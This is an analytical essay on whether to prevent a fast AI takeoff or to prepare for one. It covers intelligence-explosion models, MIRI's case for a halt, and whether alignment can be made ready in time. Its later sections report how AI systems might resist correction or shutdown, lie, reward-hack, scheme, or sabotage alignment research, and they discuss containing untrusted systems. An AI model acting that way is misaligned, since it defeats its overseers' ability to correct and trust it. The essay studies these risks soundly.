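# Preventing a Fast AI Takeoff versus Preparing to Survive One

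## What a fast takeoff is, and what it means to prevent, slow or prepare for one

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or less, too quick for ordinary institutions to respond. None has happened yet. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the term now covers any large acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. An intelligence explosion need not be a fast takeoff, because it could unfold over years or stall well short of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks.

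Speed matters because a fast takeoff would leave little time to finish any alignment work not done before it began. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. Some people conclude that safety effort should go first to stopping the takeoff, and others that it should go first to preparing for it. Much of their disagreement is about how the feedback loop behaves.

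### The feedback loop

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI systems can write better AI software, design better chips or, through robots, build more chips. Training a leading new model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a large stock of the chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. A takeoff within months would therefore have to come mainly from software, running on existing compute (the hardware and operations that train and run AI systems).

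The loop starts with labour, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large an automated research staff one company could run. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives some 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million after accounting for uncertainty, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, but it might cost far more.

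This workforce then looks for ways to improve the AI system. A more efficient system lets the company run more copies on the same hardware, and a more capable one makes each copy a better researcher. The company uses the improved system for the next round of research, which starts with a larger and better workforce.

Whether the rounds speed up or slow down depends on the returns to research effort, written r. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so each doubling of software quality takes more labour than the last, but in this loop each doubling also supplies more labour. If r is below 1, the added labour doesn't keep up with the growing difficulty, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress is steady. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

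Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality, A, as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here E is effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises when λ exceeds β, which is the same as r, or λ/β, being greater than 1.

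Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 used historical data from three subfields of AI research to produce central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth at the present pace takes about five weeks. This gives their headline figure of a tenfold speed-up within about 1.5 years, which holds only if research is fully automated from the start, r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

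The estimates of r could be wrong in either direction. They come from years in which compute grew quickly alongside software, so some of the gains credited to better methods may have come from more hardware, and r would then be lower in a loop that runs on fixed hardware. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including these would raise r. Ho and Whitfill had to estimate the number of researchers from the number of published authors. After making their own adjustments, Davidson and colleagues estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that the software loop alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

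### What could slow the loop

Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that inherently take time. Of these, r captures only diminishing returns.

Compute is the most disputed bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million automated researchers with no chips to experiment on might achieve little. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how readily labour can substitute for compute, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution (σ). They used wages, chip rental prices, headcounts and estimated compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, they cannot, and the shortage eventually stalls the feedback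 loop.

Whitfill and Wu got both answers, depending on how they measured compute. When they used raw research compute, σ was 2.58. When they used the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour yields nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive as they grew. If the second estimate is right, a software-only explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They cannot tell from their 27 observations which estimate is right. They also assumed that the ratio of research compute to training compute was the same across all firms and years, because they had nothing better to use.

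A shortage of data may limit progress in some fields but not others. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. But in mathematics and coding, models can generate attempts and learn from whether they succeed. AI research also offers many quick tests of this kind, more than biology does.

Anthropic has already met a small version of the problem posed by tasks that resist automation. Its AI model, Claude, writes so much code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such bottlenecks need not be permanent. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology raises the amount of research done per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, though how fast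 that share shrinks in practice is unknown. The model also leaves out experimental and training compute, so it doesn't address Whitfill and Wu's argument.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks others have neglected time as a source of friction. His central quantity is the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. In the smooth equation above, capability reaches infinity by a definite date whenever r is greater than 1, but real loops move in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many steps fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the steps become. Capability could reach infinity only if generation times shrank towards zero quickly enough, as in the series one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on. Ord thinks this highly unlikely. He finds it more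 plausible that growth would speed up from a human pace to a machine pace, continue for a while as a much steeper exponential, and then flatten out.

In the 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, but a frontier training run can now take three months or more. To keep that pace, each run would have to deliver several doublings at once, or the gains would have to come without retraining. Chan and colleagues say that repeatedly improving the same model might avoid the problem, but that it is unclear how far this can go.

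Ord's result rules out much less than it may seem to. A constant tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of human-paced progress each year, which he considers dangerous. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion, since the outcome depends on how returns behave along the whole path. An r of 1.4 today is some evidence, but not very strong, about r after several more doublings.

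### How far automation has gone

The newest figures, relayed by Chan and colleagues, come from the developers themselves. Anthropic reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% in early spring. OpenAI says that AI assists in practically all parts of the company, and Google says that AI plays a part in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. But GPT-6, OpenAI's current flagship, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

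The share of code written by AI does not directly show how much AI speeds up progress, and how to convert one into the other is disputed. Anthropic has put the productivity gain from its Mythos model at roughly fourfold, and estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, disputes this with a guess that speeding up research labour about fivefold would already double the pace. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute with the public evidence on automated research. That evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, according to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

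Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough for the loop to sustain itself, but are probably approaching that threshold. They rely on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine when AI systems could accelerate progress with no growth in human labour or training compute. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they estimate at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5 on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity, which must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, to meet the condition.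 From engineers' reported speed-ups, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising.

They call the calibration very rough, and one estimate they cite would change the result. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, and nothing else changes, the requirement falls to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. "Not yet" is a fair reading of the central figures, but the margin is small.

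### Preventing, slowing and preparing

Prevention means trying to lower the chance of a fast takeoff, and preparation means trying to raise the chance of a good outcome if one happens. Chan and colleagues recommend some of each, under the headings of constraining an explosion and adapting to one.

Prevention assumes that somebody can choose to avoid a fast takeoff. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the campaigning Future of Life Institute, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues that an explosion becomes far more probable if companies decide to automate AI research, and that they need not. One option is a halt, which stops general AI capabilities from advancing but leaves existing systems in use. Another is a managed slowdown, in which progress continues at a rate that the parties set and check by agreement. Anthropic, as quoted by The Decoder, has allowed for both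 approaches by saying that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up.

Three cases test these definitions. In the first, governments halt general capabilities at roughly human level but leave existing systems in use. This is prevention rather than a managed slowdown, because the permitted rate of advance is zero. However, millions of capable automated researchers would keep running, and if they were allowed to work on AI, the labour half of the loop would already be in place. Unused chips and ideas could also accumulate during the halt, creating an overhang that could make progress sudden when the halt ends. A badly designed halt might therefore raise the chance of a fast takeoff. It would still count as prevention, because the definition depends on what an action is meant to do, whether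 or not it works.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey published in 2024, machine learning researchers assessed the argument that AI-run research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. Such an acceleration would be an intelligence explosion, but not a fast takeoff if the climb from human-level to far superhuman AI took the full five years. An agreement that stretched a one-year climb to five years would prevent a fast takeoff but not the explosion. If scarce compute slowed the climb instead, nobody would have prevented anything. The average pace can mislead, though, because later doublings come faster. In the 17-month calculation, the last four of the nine doublings take about three months. At the same proportions, they would fit into the final year of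 a five-year explosion. The important questions are how long the dangerous stretch lasts and whether courts, legislatures and safety researchers can do anything useful during it.

A reporting rule is harder to classify as prevention or preparation. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report, among other things, the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, and Ord suggests that frontier laboratories report their generation times. A regulator could use such numbers to order a pause, which is prevention, or to activate emergency plans and speed up defences, which is preparation, so under the definitions the rule belongs to both. Its supporters would have to choose between the two only when they specified what happens once a reported number crosses a threshold.

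## The argument from intractable alignment to prevention

The case for putting prevention first starts from pessimism about alignment and ends with advice about where effort should go. It has four premises:

1. A fast takeoff with unaligned systems would probably be catastrophic.
2. Researchers cannot get alignment ready in time for such a takeoff.
3. Governance can avoid the takeoff.
4. An added unit of effort lowers the risk more through governance than through preparation.

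If all four are true, governance should come first. Governance here means laws, treaties and binding rules for companies, and the campaigning for them. Preparation covers alignment research and defences such as better cybersecurity.

### From hard alignment to a treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has shifted its focus from technical research to policy, gives the fullest account of why a takeoff would go badly. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a system able to complete long, difficult tasks must keep pursuing its objective despite obstacles. Attempts to correct the system or shut it down are obstacles, and extra resources help with almost any objective. A superintelligent system with the wrong goal would therefore resist its developers, who would lose the chance to fix their mistake. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction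 above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

Few experts give estimates that high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI's governance researchers. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They argue that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. None of these figures is conditional on a fast takeoff, so they support the first premise only loosely. Someone who puts the overall danger at 10% might still expect a fast takeoff to end in disaster.

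MIRI argues that current training shapes how a system behaves but does not reliably determine what goals it pursues, and that some failures would appear only in systems too powerful to correct. It thinks solving alignment could take several generations of researchers.

Even if MIRI is right about both the danger and how hard alignment is, it doesn't follow that anyone should work on a treaty, because that difficulty does not make a treaty easy to reach. Alignment could be beyond today's researchers while the United States and China also distrust each other too much to sign anything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the same MIRI team, lists points on which readers may disagree, with separate entries for the difficulty of alignment, whether states could reach a lasting consensus on a halt, and whether anyone could enforce it.

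Some people accept that a halt might be the best outcome but see no way to achieve it. A commenter on the forum post *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* compared a halt to every member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, pledging to stop producing oil within ten years. Such a pledge is physically possible, but the commenter put its probability at approximately zero.

Governments might be more willing to agree to a treaty if they believed alignment was hard. Barnett and Scher assume that a misaligned superintelligence would cause extinction whoever built it. A government that believed this and expected alignment to fail would have little reason to race, since winning would be as bad as losing. But a government that gave alignment even odds of working might still prefer its own attempt to a rival's. Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once leaders understand the risk, and they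 concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. So even on their account, the difficulty of alignment would lead to a treaty only if campaigners convinced governments of it in time.

### Stop, shift or continue

Pessimists about alignment draw three different conclusions about technical work, and a good argument for one can be a poor argument for another.

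The most drastic conclusion is that technical alignment work should stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, came close to this view in early 2024. Both thought that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should instead enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

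In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He argues that much alignment work, though not all of it, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He also thinks it leaves the main danger untouched, because widespread superhuman systems would make weapons such as engineered viruses much easier to develop. An aligned system might refuse to help, but somebody else could build one that didn't, or strip the safeguards from an existing one. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

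A milder conclusion is that the next dollar or hour should go to governance. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning about where to give, has written that public advocacy is probably the best thing "on the margin" for preventing extinction, because technical alignment research is less neglected and unlikely to succeed in time. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he was most optimistic about advocacy for government rules that would pause or slow AI development. By *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he had become a bit more confident that a moratorium was the best political outcome, largely because it also deals with problems other than alignment. His advice concerns additional resources, so someone could follow it without wanting any alignment researchers to quit.

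People can also support a halt and continue the technical work. Companies have sometimes defended building more capable AI on the ground that alignment researchers need advanced systems to study. The page *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the companion website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that existing systems already provide enough material to occupy researchers for decades, so companies can stop building more capable ones.

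Scher and colleagues' treaty depends on this research continuing. Their suggested conditions for lifting the halt include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems and a consensus that its methods work. If everyone stopped technical work when the halt began, nobody could meet those conditions. Supporters who want to stop technical work but still build superintelligence eventually therefore need another way to end the halt, such as relying on the enhanced humans Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind.

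The three conclusions need different evidence. Stopping technical work is justified only if that work is worthless or harmful. Shifting resources to governance requires only that the next unit of effort achieve more there than in technical work. Supporting a halt while research continues requires neither claim, since a person can think a halt worthwhile without ranking it above anything else.

### Comparing two uses of the same effort

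A simple model makes the comparison between governance and preparation explicit. Let p be the chance of a fast takeoff, s the chance of surviving it, and c the chance of an AI catastrophe if no fast takeoff happens. The total risk is then

p(1−s) + (1−p)c.

The first term is the risk from a takeoff that goes badly, and the second is the risk that remains if there is no takeoff.

Suppose that a given amount of effort could either lower p by Δp or raise s by Δs. Lowering p moves some probability from a world with risk 1−s to a world with risk c, so it saves Δp(1−s−c). Raising s helps only if the takeoff happens, so it saves pΔs. Prevention does more when

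Δp(1−s−c) > pΔs.

If p = 0.4, s = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the starting risk is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| What the effort achieves | Total risk afterwards | Risk saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance of a takeoff from 40% to 38% | 40.4% | 1.6 points |
| Raises the chance of surviving one from 10% to 15% | 40.0% | 2.0 points |
| Raises the chance of surviving one from 10% to 11% | 41.6% | 0.4 points |

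Prevention loses to preparation in the second row but easily beats it in the third, although the chance of survival starts at 10% in both. The result depends on how much preparation improves that chance. With these numbers, lowering p by one point is worth as much as raising s by two, so preparation would have to raise s by more than four points to beat the first row.

This exchange rate, (1−s−c)/p, depends little on the starting value of s. If s were zero instead of 10%, lowering p by one point would do as much good as raising s by 2.25 points, instead of 2. The chance of a takeoff matters more. At p = 0.8, lowering p by one point does only as much good as raising s by one point, because preparation is more likely to be needed. People who think a takeoff is nearly certain therefore have a reason to favour preparation, unless they also think governance can change p a lot.

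The most awkward quantity for alignment pessimists is c, the chance of catastrophe without a fast takeoff. If alignment might take generations, a climb to superintelligence over five or ten years could end as badly as one that took months. Suppose that c is 0.85 and s, the chance of surviving a fast takeoff, is still 0.1. Lowering p, the chance of a fast takeoff, by two percentage points now lowers the total risk by only a tenth of a point, because avoiding the fast takeoff still leaves an 85% chance of catastrophe. If c were above 0.9, preventing the takeoff would raise the total risk. Prevention can also lose its benefit under optimistic assumptions. With a 90% chance of surviving a fast takeoff and a 10% chance of catastrophe without one, avoiding the takeoff doesn't change the total risk.

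MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence whether takeoff would be fast or slow, which would lower c as well as p. Barnett and Scher assume only that AI will go from roughly human-level to superhuman in less than a decade, and possibly much faster, so their case for a halt doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. Preventing a fast takeoff while letting AI progress continue makes most sense to someone who thinks a slower takeoff would give researchers and governments enough time to cope. That person has to be less pessimistic about alignment than MIRI, at least if researchers get a few more years.

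A halt would not bring c to zero. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI under their preferred halt as low, but the risk of bad lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship, as middling. They also call the halt an incomplete strategy, because the world would still have to decide how to proceed afterwards.

The model can also show when technical research would do more harm than good, as Nielsen fears. In the example, a project that raises s by one point reduces risk by 0.4 points. If it also speeds up capabilities enough to raise p by half a point, it adds 0.4 points of risk, which cancels the benefit. The result depends on the project, because a finding that helps developers build more capable systems is more likely to raise p than a method for detecting deception that they couldn't use for anything else.

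### Low odds and low returns

Much of the argument for prevention moves from "alignment will probably fail" to "more alignment work is not worth funding". But a low chance of survival (s) doesn't determine how much more work would raise that chance (Δs). Survival might be unlikely because the problem resists every attempt, in which case more work would add little, or because hardly anyone competent has tried, in which case the next few researchers could add a lot.

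*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 forum post, takes the second view. It agrees that the field is not on track, that few people are doing relevant work, and that current methods will fail once humans can no longer supervise the systems. But it calls alignment a solvable machine learning problem and calls for more effort on it. A reader could accept all of MIRI's claims about the present state of the field and still want to fund technical research.

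MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would work, because the people in charge would have to recognise which proposals were safe. Too few experts can do this, and whoever hired them would need the same expertise to tell them apart from people with incentives to oversell their own ideas. The programme would also have to be willing to reject every proposal if none was good enough. If this is right, extra funding would bring low returns, because it would mostly pay for more proposals that nobody can reliably judge.

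*The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) describes how such a failure could persist, using two hypothetical researchers. Alice works on a hard and important problem, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on something easier. He has results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though his results do not address any probable bottleneck. Over time the field fills with people like Bob.

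This would explain why a larger field might not increase s much. The next grant could still help, though, because a funder who could tell Alice from Bob might pay Alice to stay. If MIRI is right that almost nobody can make such judgements, few funders could do this. But both arguments rest on opinions about other people's research, and researchers who think the field is making progress would reject those opinions.

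Barnett and Scher also make the judgement about Δs that the comparison requires. They say they focus on a halt because of how likely different scenarios are and how far work within each would reduce the risk. They see useful work to do in scenarios without a halt, but they don't expect it to "substantially reduce risk". They support this judgement with little evidence beyond their general case that those scenarios are dangerous.

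Dickens considers the question in terms of funding. In a landscape report for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, he reviewed 34 areas of interest, identified 77 organisations in the relevant fields, and concluded that advocacy and communication to get policies implemented were neglected. He suggests elsewhere, in a comparison of work on AI and animals with work on AI safety, that the value of extra funding may be inversely proportional to the amount already invested.

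The same rule would favour advocacy over technical research only under a further assumption about how much each field can achieve with its funding. Suppose that spending F on a field reduces risk by k × ln F, so that each doubling of the budget reduces risk by the same amount. The next dollar then reduces risk by k/F. If advocacy has a tenth of alignment's funding and k is the same in both fields, the next dollar achieves ten times as much in advocacy. But if, at the same funding levels, doubling the advocacy budget achieves only a twentieth as much as doubling the alignment budget, the next dollar achieves twice as much in alignment. Neglect may often be a good reason to consider a field, but it doesn't replace an estimate of what the field can achieve.

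Similar estimates of danger can also lead to different advice. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research describes five situations that differ in how much political will there is to address the problem. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the best situation and 75% in the worst. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited compute for reducing the risk. In Plan E, almost nobody is making a dedicated effort, and the main task is to build political will.

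Greenblatt recommends aiming most effort at Plans C and D, where political will is low and much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies, even though the 68-point gap between the best and worst cases seems like an overwhelming argument for politics. The gap measures what the world would gain by moving all the way from the worst case to the best. A campaign that raised the chance of the best case by one percentage point, and lowered the chance of the worst by the same amount, would save about 0.7 points. Whether a given amount of campaigning can do that is the same kind of question as whether a given amount of research can raise s.

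Another argument for prioritizing prevention comes from Krueger (2026), who contends in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* that efforts to make society more resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. David Krueger is a safety researcher at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and heads Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI. His argument counts against spending on resilience to harms such as job losses while the risk of extinction goes unaddressed. But it doesn't favor preventing a takeoff over preparing for one, because successful preparation would also avoid extinction.

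Critics of governance can make the same mistake about treaties. The commenter who put the chance of an oil pledge at zero was talking about the odds of success, but work towards a halt could be worthwhile even if a halt is unlikely. If campaigning raised the chance of an effective halt from 5% to 8%, failure would still be by far the most likely outcome, but the three added percentage points could be worth more than any available research project. Barnett and Scher's immediate request is also smaller than a halt. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments later decide that they must. Governments wouldn't need to agree now about how dangerous AI is to build it.

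If researchers cannot raise s and campaigners cannot lower p, both sides of the inequality are zero and the comparison gives no guidance. Pessimism about one option is not evidence that the other works. Someone who believes MIRI about alignment and the sceptics about treaties would have to look for a third kind of effort or decide on other grounds, such as cost.

### What the model leaves out

The inequality assumes that a failed attempt at prevention does no harm, which might not be true. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of lowering p by ten points. If failure changes nothing, the expected reduction in p is three points, which lowers the risk by 2.4 points at the earlier values. Now suppose failure raises p by three points, perhaps because cautious developers stop while reckless ones carry on. The expected reduction in p shrinks to 0.9 points, and the reduction in risk to about 0.7. The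 campaign would still be worth running, but preparation that added two points to s would lower the risk more.

Failure could also raise c. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to centralise AI hardware and track researchers, though they think the present course carries a far greater danger of authoritarian rule. If a failed campaign left p unchanged but raised c by two points, the expected saving would fall from 2.4 to about 1.6. An agreement could also fail after years of apparent success. Scher and colleagues describe leaders who suspect a secret project and must weigh the chance that it builds superintelligence against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building it themselves.

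The model also leaves out time. It has a single p and a single s, but a halt may postpone a takeoff without cancelling it. The halt's value then depends on what improves during the delay. If researchers used the extra years to raise the chance of survival from 10% to 50%, a later takeoff would be far less deadly. If they learned nothing, the halt would still benefit the people alive during the delay, but it would not make the takeoff any safer. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but they warn that it might not be enough.

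Δp and Δs also differ between people and organisations. A researcher who is good at finding flaws in training methods may be a poor lobbyist, and a foundation may be able to pay for work that a company cannot. Both values change as money arrives. The first few capable people to work on verifying a treaty might achieve more than the next hundred, so the best use of a large budget could be to fund a mixture of work, even if the next dollar is best spent on governance.

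Barnett and Scher think a national project, in which the United States races to build advanced AI ahead of its rivals, would be reckless. But they expect many of the same research projects to be useful for both a national project and the halt they propose. Stopping the spread of AI technology would help to enforce a halt, and it would also keep a national project's systems away from terrorists. In either case, governments need to know what rival countries' AI systems can do.

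The off switch is another example, since MIRI hopes governments could also use it to shut down some AI systems temporarily in smaller emergencies. If a project like this lowered p by one point and raised s by three, it would reduce the risk by almost two points at the values used above. The effort in the table that went entirely into prevention reduced it by only 1.6 points.

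## Whether alignment can be made ready for a sudden jump

People who doubt that alignment will be ready for a fast takeoff often call the problem intractable, which can mean four things. Alignment might be impossible in principle. It might be impossible with present methods. It might be possible, but not in the time left. Or researchers might be unable to confirm that a method works until someone builds a system that could cause a disaster if the method fails.

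Hardly anyone claims that alignment is impossible in principle. Even Yudkowsky has said he thinks ordinary human science could solve it, given a century and unlimited retries. In 2022 he announced a strategy of "death with dignity" for MIRI, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). His post predicted that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard", which is a claim about what people will do, not about what is possible.

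The argument for prevention depends on the claim that there would be too little time to make alignment ready. Showing that present methods fail is not enough, because better ones could arrive before or during the takeoff. Developers must also be able to confirm that a method works, since alignment is ready only if they have good grounds for relying on it. If they can't tell whether a method works, using it is a gamble even if it happens to succeed. But if no amount of time would make confirmation possible, a temporary halt would only postpone the gamble. The case for a temporary halt is therefore strongest if researchers could solve alignment and check the solution within decades but not within months.

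### The case for pessimism

Scher and colleagues start from how AI systems are trained. An automated process sets hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine how the system behaves. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in the weights associated with particular inputs or outputs, but they can't say with certainty why a system made a given choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. They also can't edit the weights to give a system a chosen goal.

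The systems also keep misbehaving. Users can still get round a model's safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks. Models lie to users and engage in reward hacking, exploiting loopholes to score well on a task without doing what the developer wanted. Scher and colleagues' intuition is that a field that has not solved these easier problems is unlikely to solve much harder ones before the first superintelligence. Developers may also tolerate some of the failures, since a company that can patch a chatbot next week has little reason to hold it back until nobody can jailbreak it.

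Yudkowsky and Soares make a more fundamental argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the companion website to their book. "Before" is the period when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, so researchers can survive failed tests. "After" begins when a system, or group of systems, could kill everyone if it preferred to. Researchers must test their methods Before, but the methods have to work After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to checking whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good behaviour is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

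Researchers could trick a weak system into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but they would only be testing a system weak enough to be fooled, and the weapons involved would be imaginary. They could instead study a system's internal states and predict what it would do with real power. That prediction would rest on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, which nobody could have tested on a system that could really seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newtonian mechanics passed countless tests but would still give wrong results for sending a payload to a distant planet at near light speed. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they have strong predictive theories, but they think AI research has no such theories.

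In a passage quoted under the forum post *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything about it from earlier failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error.

How much researchers can learn from weaker systems depends partly on how fast takeoff happens. If capabilities rise in small steps, each system they test is only a little weaker than the next. A sudden jump makes the last system they can safely test a worse guide to the first dangerous one. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* estimated that three years of working with near-human systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

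### Giving the research to AI systems

The main reply to the claim about time is that AI systems could do the alignment research themselves, during the takeoff if necessary. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that he is most frightened by scenarios in which AI labour speeds up capabilities while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. He wants developers to aim first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), meaning AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

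Carlsmith argues that an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who thinks humans could align a superintelligence unaided should therefore accept that they could build an alignment MVP. Humans might also be able to build the MVP even if they can't align a superintelligence directly, and it could then help with the rest of the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a dilemma in their book and in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They argue that a human-level AI would be too weak to solve alignment, just as human researchers have been. In seventy years, scientists have made only a little progress towards understanding intelligence well enough to craft it deliberately. An AI that could solve alignment would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such a system unless alignment had already been solved.

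One answer is that alignment research may need more labour, not exceptional insight. If one company could run the equivalent of millions of human researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, human-level systems might do decades of work quickly without any of them surpassing the best people. Critics of the dilemma say the systems would need to be trustworthy enough for long research projects, which is less demanding than superhuman insight. This helps only if a large amount of competent work can solve alignment. Running more systems might lead to little progress if the problem needs a few ideas that competent researchers don't have.

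Another answer is to increase AI capability in small steps. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, describe such a programme in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Developers first establish that one generation of AI is not scheming, meaning that it is not pursuing a hidden objective. That generation then helps them align and check a slightly more capable successor, which helps with the next, and so on. This makes the dilemma much less severe, because no system has to align one far more capable than itself.

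The risk builds up over the steps, though. If each step has an independent 98% chance of success, ten in a row will all succeed about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that drops to about 60%. A fast takeoff would also leave less time to check each step.

Carlsmith also thinks there will probably be useful systems between the weak ones and the dangerous ones. He expects any AI capable of escaping human control to be capable of expert-level alignment research too, so somebody would probably have systems able to do that research for at least some time before humans lost control. However, a scheming system might sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Developers can try to contain systems they don't trust, limiting the harm those systems could do while still getting useful work from them.

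### Telling good research from bad

Yudkowsky and Soares add that humans could not recognise a correct solution if an AI produced one. Developers could reject flawed plans until they received one that looked sound, but that plan might still have flaws and be too complicated for them to notice.

Carlsmith is optimistic about alignment work that experiments or formal proofs can check, because people have a fairly good record of judging ordinary science. He is more worried about conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it and on which experts already disagree. He proposes automating the checkable work first, then using it to develop better ways of judging the rest.

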